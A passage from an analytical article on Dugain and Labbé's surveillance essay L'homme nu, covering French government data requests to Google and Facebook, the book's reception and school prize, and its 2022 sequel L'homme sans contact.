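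The point about regulation assumes that governments want companies to hold less data, but governments also request that data, which strengthens the book's case. Tréguer describes a "Snowden paradox", in which reforms after 2013 mostly gave large-scale surveillance a firmer legal basis instead of reducing it. In France, the Interior Ministry, whose misuse of police power Labbé had spent years investigating, set up a contact group with the technology companies in 2015, and they went on to grant a larger share of French requests for data. Between the first half of 2013 and the first half of 2017, requests to Google rose from 2,011 to 5,661, and the share it granted rose from 49% to 63%. Over the same period, requests to Facebook rose from 1,547 to 4,700, and the share it granted rose from 39% to 74%.

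The companies have no police or prisons, so their data poses the kind of danger that "dictatorship" suggests mainly when a state uses it. The claim of dictatorship therefore depends heavily on the claim of a pact. If the agencies get the data through legal orders, under a law that an elected Congress can allow to lapse, the United States has a serious problem with secrecy and weak oversight, but it is not a dictatorship. The book's language fits the situation of foreigners better. A French person whose emails are on an American server cannot vote for Congress, and American intelligence can target that person because they are not American.

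### Reception

The paperback carries praise from two publications. *Le Figaro littéraire* wrote that the book presents itself as the black book of the digital revolution, which describes the book more than it judges it. *Le Point*, where Labbé had worked for at least twelve years, was warmer, saying that readers would never look at their iPhone in the same way again. That quotation is undated. It may have run before the summer of 2016, when Labbé was still a reporter there, or after he had left on bad terms, which would make the praise more generous. He was working for *Le Canard enchaîné* by the time the paperback came out. Publishers choose quotations that will sell a book, so these two don't show what less friendly reviewers thought.

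The book also won the "Lire l'économie" prize for secondary schools. According to the Académie de Clermont-Ferrand (2024), a regional education authority, the prize goes to an economics book published in the current calendar year, and all lycée classes can take part. If the publication rule was the same then, *L'homme nu* won in 2016. It was a slightly odd choice, since the defence ministry's library files the book under electronic surveillance and the right to privacy. But the prize is meant for books that make economics accessible and give pupils material to work with, and a short, alarming essay about the companies behind their phones would do that well. The award shows that the book reached teenagers and their teachers, but not that anyone had checked the claim about the pact.

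### L'homme sans contact (2022)

Dugain returned to the subject alone in *Transparence* (2019), a novel about a data company that offers immortality. He and Labbé then wrote *L'homme sans contact* (2022), a sequel to their essay, for a different publisher, Éditions de l'Observatoire. It is less about who holds people's data than about what digital life does to them. Its publisher places it halfway between journalism and literary narrative. The book starts from the upheaval of the preceding years, which had greatly benefited Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, and which Dugain and Labbé expect to last. They describe a future society that does everything to avoid contact. Remote work, dating apps, contactless payment and driverless cars each remove a reason to deal with another person. They warn that people who no longer have to face anyone different from themselves risk sinking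 into a "delirious solitude" in the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Facebook had made its goal when it renamed itself Meta.

The trends are real, but they do not all reduce human contact. Contactless card payment saves a few seconds and probably doesn't affect anyone's friendships. People generally use dating apps to meet. Remote work is more likely to reduce daily contact, though someone who no longer commutes may spend the time with family or neighbours. The metaverse has attracted far fewer people than the book's picture of the future requires. The publisher also complains that politicians leave these changes out of their programmes. That may have been a fair criticism of election campaigns, but French officials were preparing a national strategy on metaverses at about the same time.

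The defence ministry's library describes *L'homme sans contact* in more political terms. According to the library, the book shows digital civilisation becoming increasingly dictatorial as human contact becomes rarer, and sets threats such as cyberwarfare beside the policies of authoritarian states like Russia. The comparison is timely for a book published in the year Russia invaded Ukraine, but it also shows the problem with the earlier book's language. Meta has real power because it can close people's accounts and sell advertisers access to their attention, but this is much less than the Russian state's power to imprison people for what they write online.

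Neither publisher's summary mentions artificial intelligence, although the second mentions driverless cars, which depend on it. The books themselves may still discuss it. *L'homme sans contact* went on sale on 2 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any discussion of it there predates the general use of chatbots. Labbé's views on artificial intelligence are unclear.
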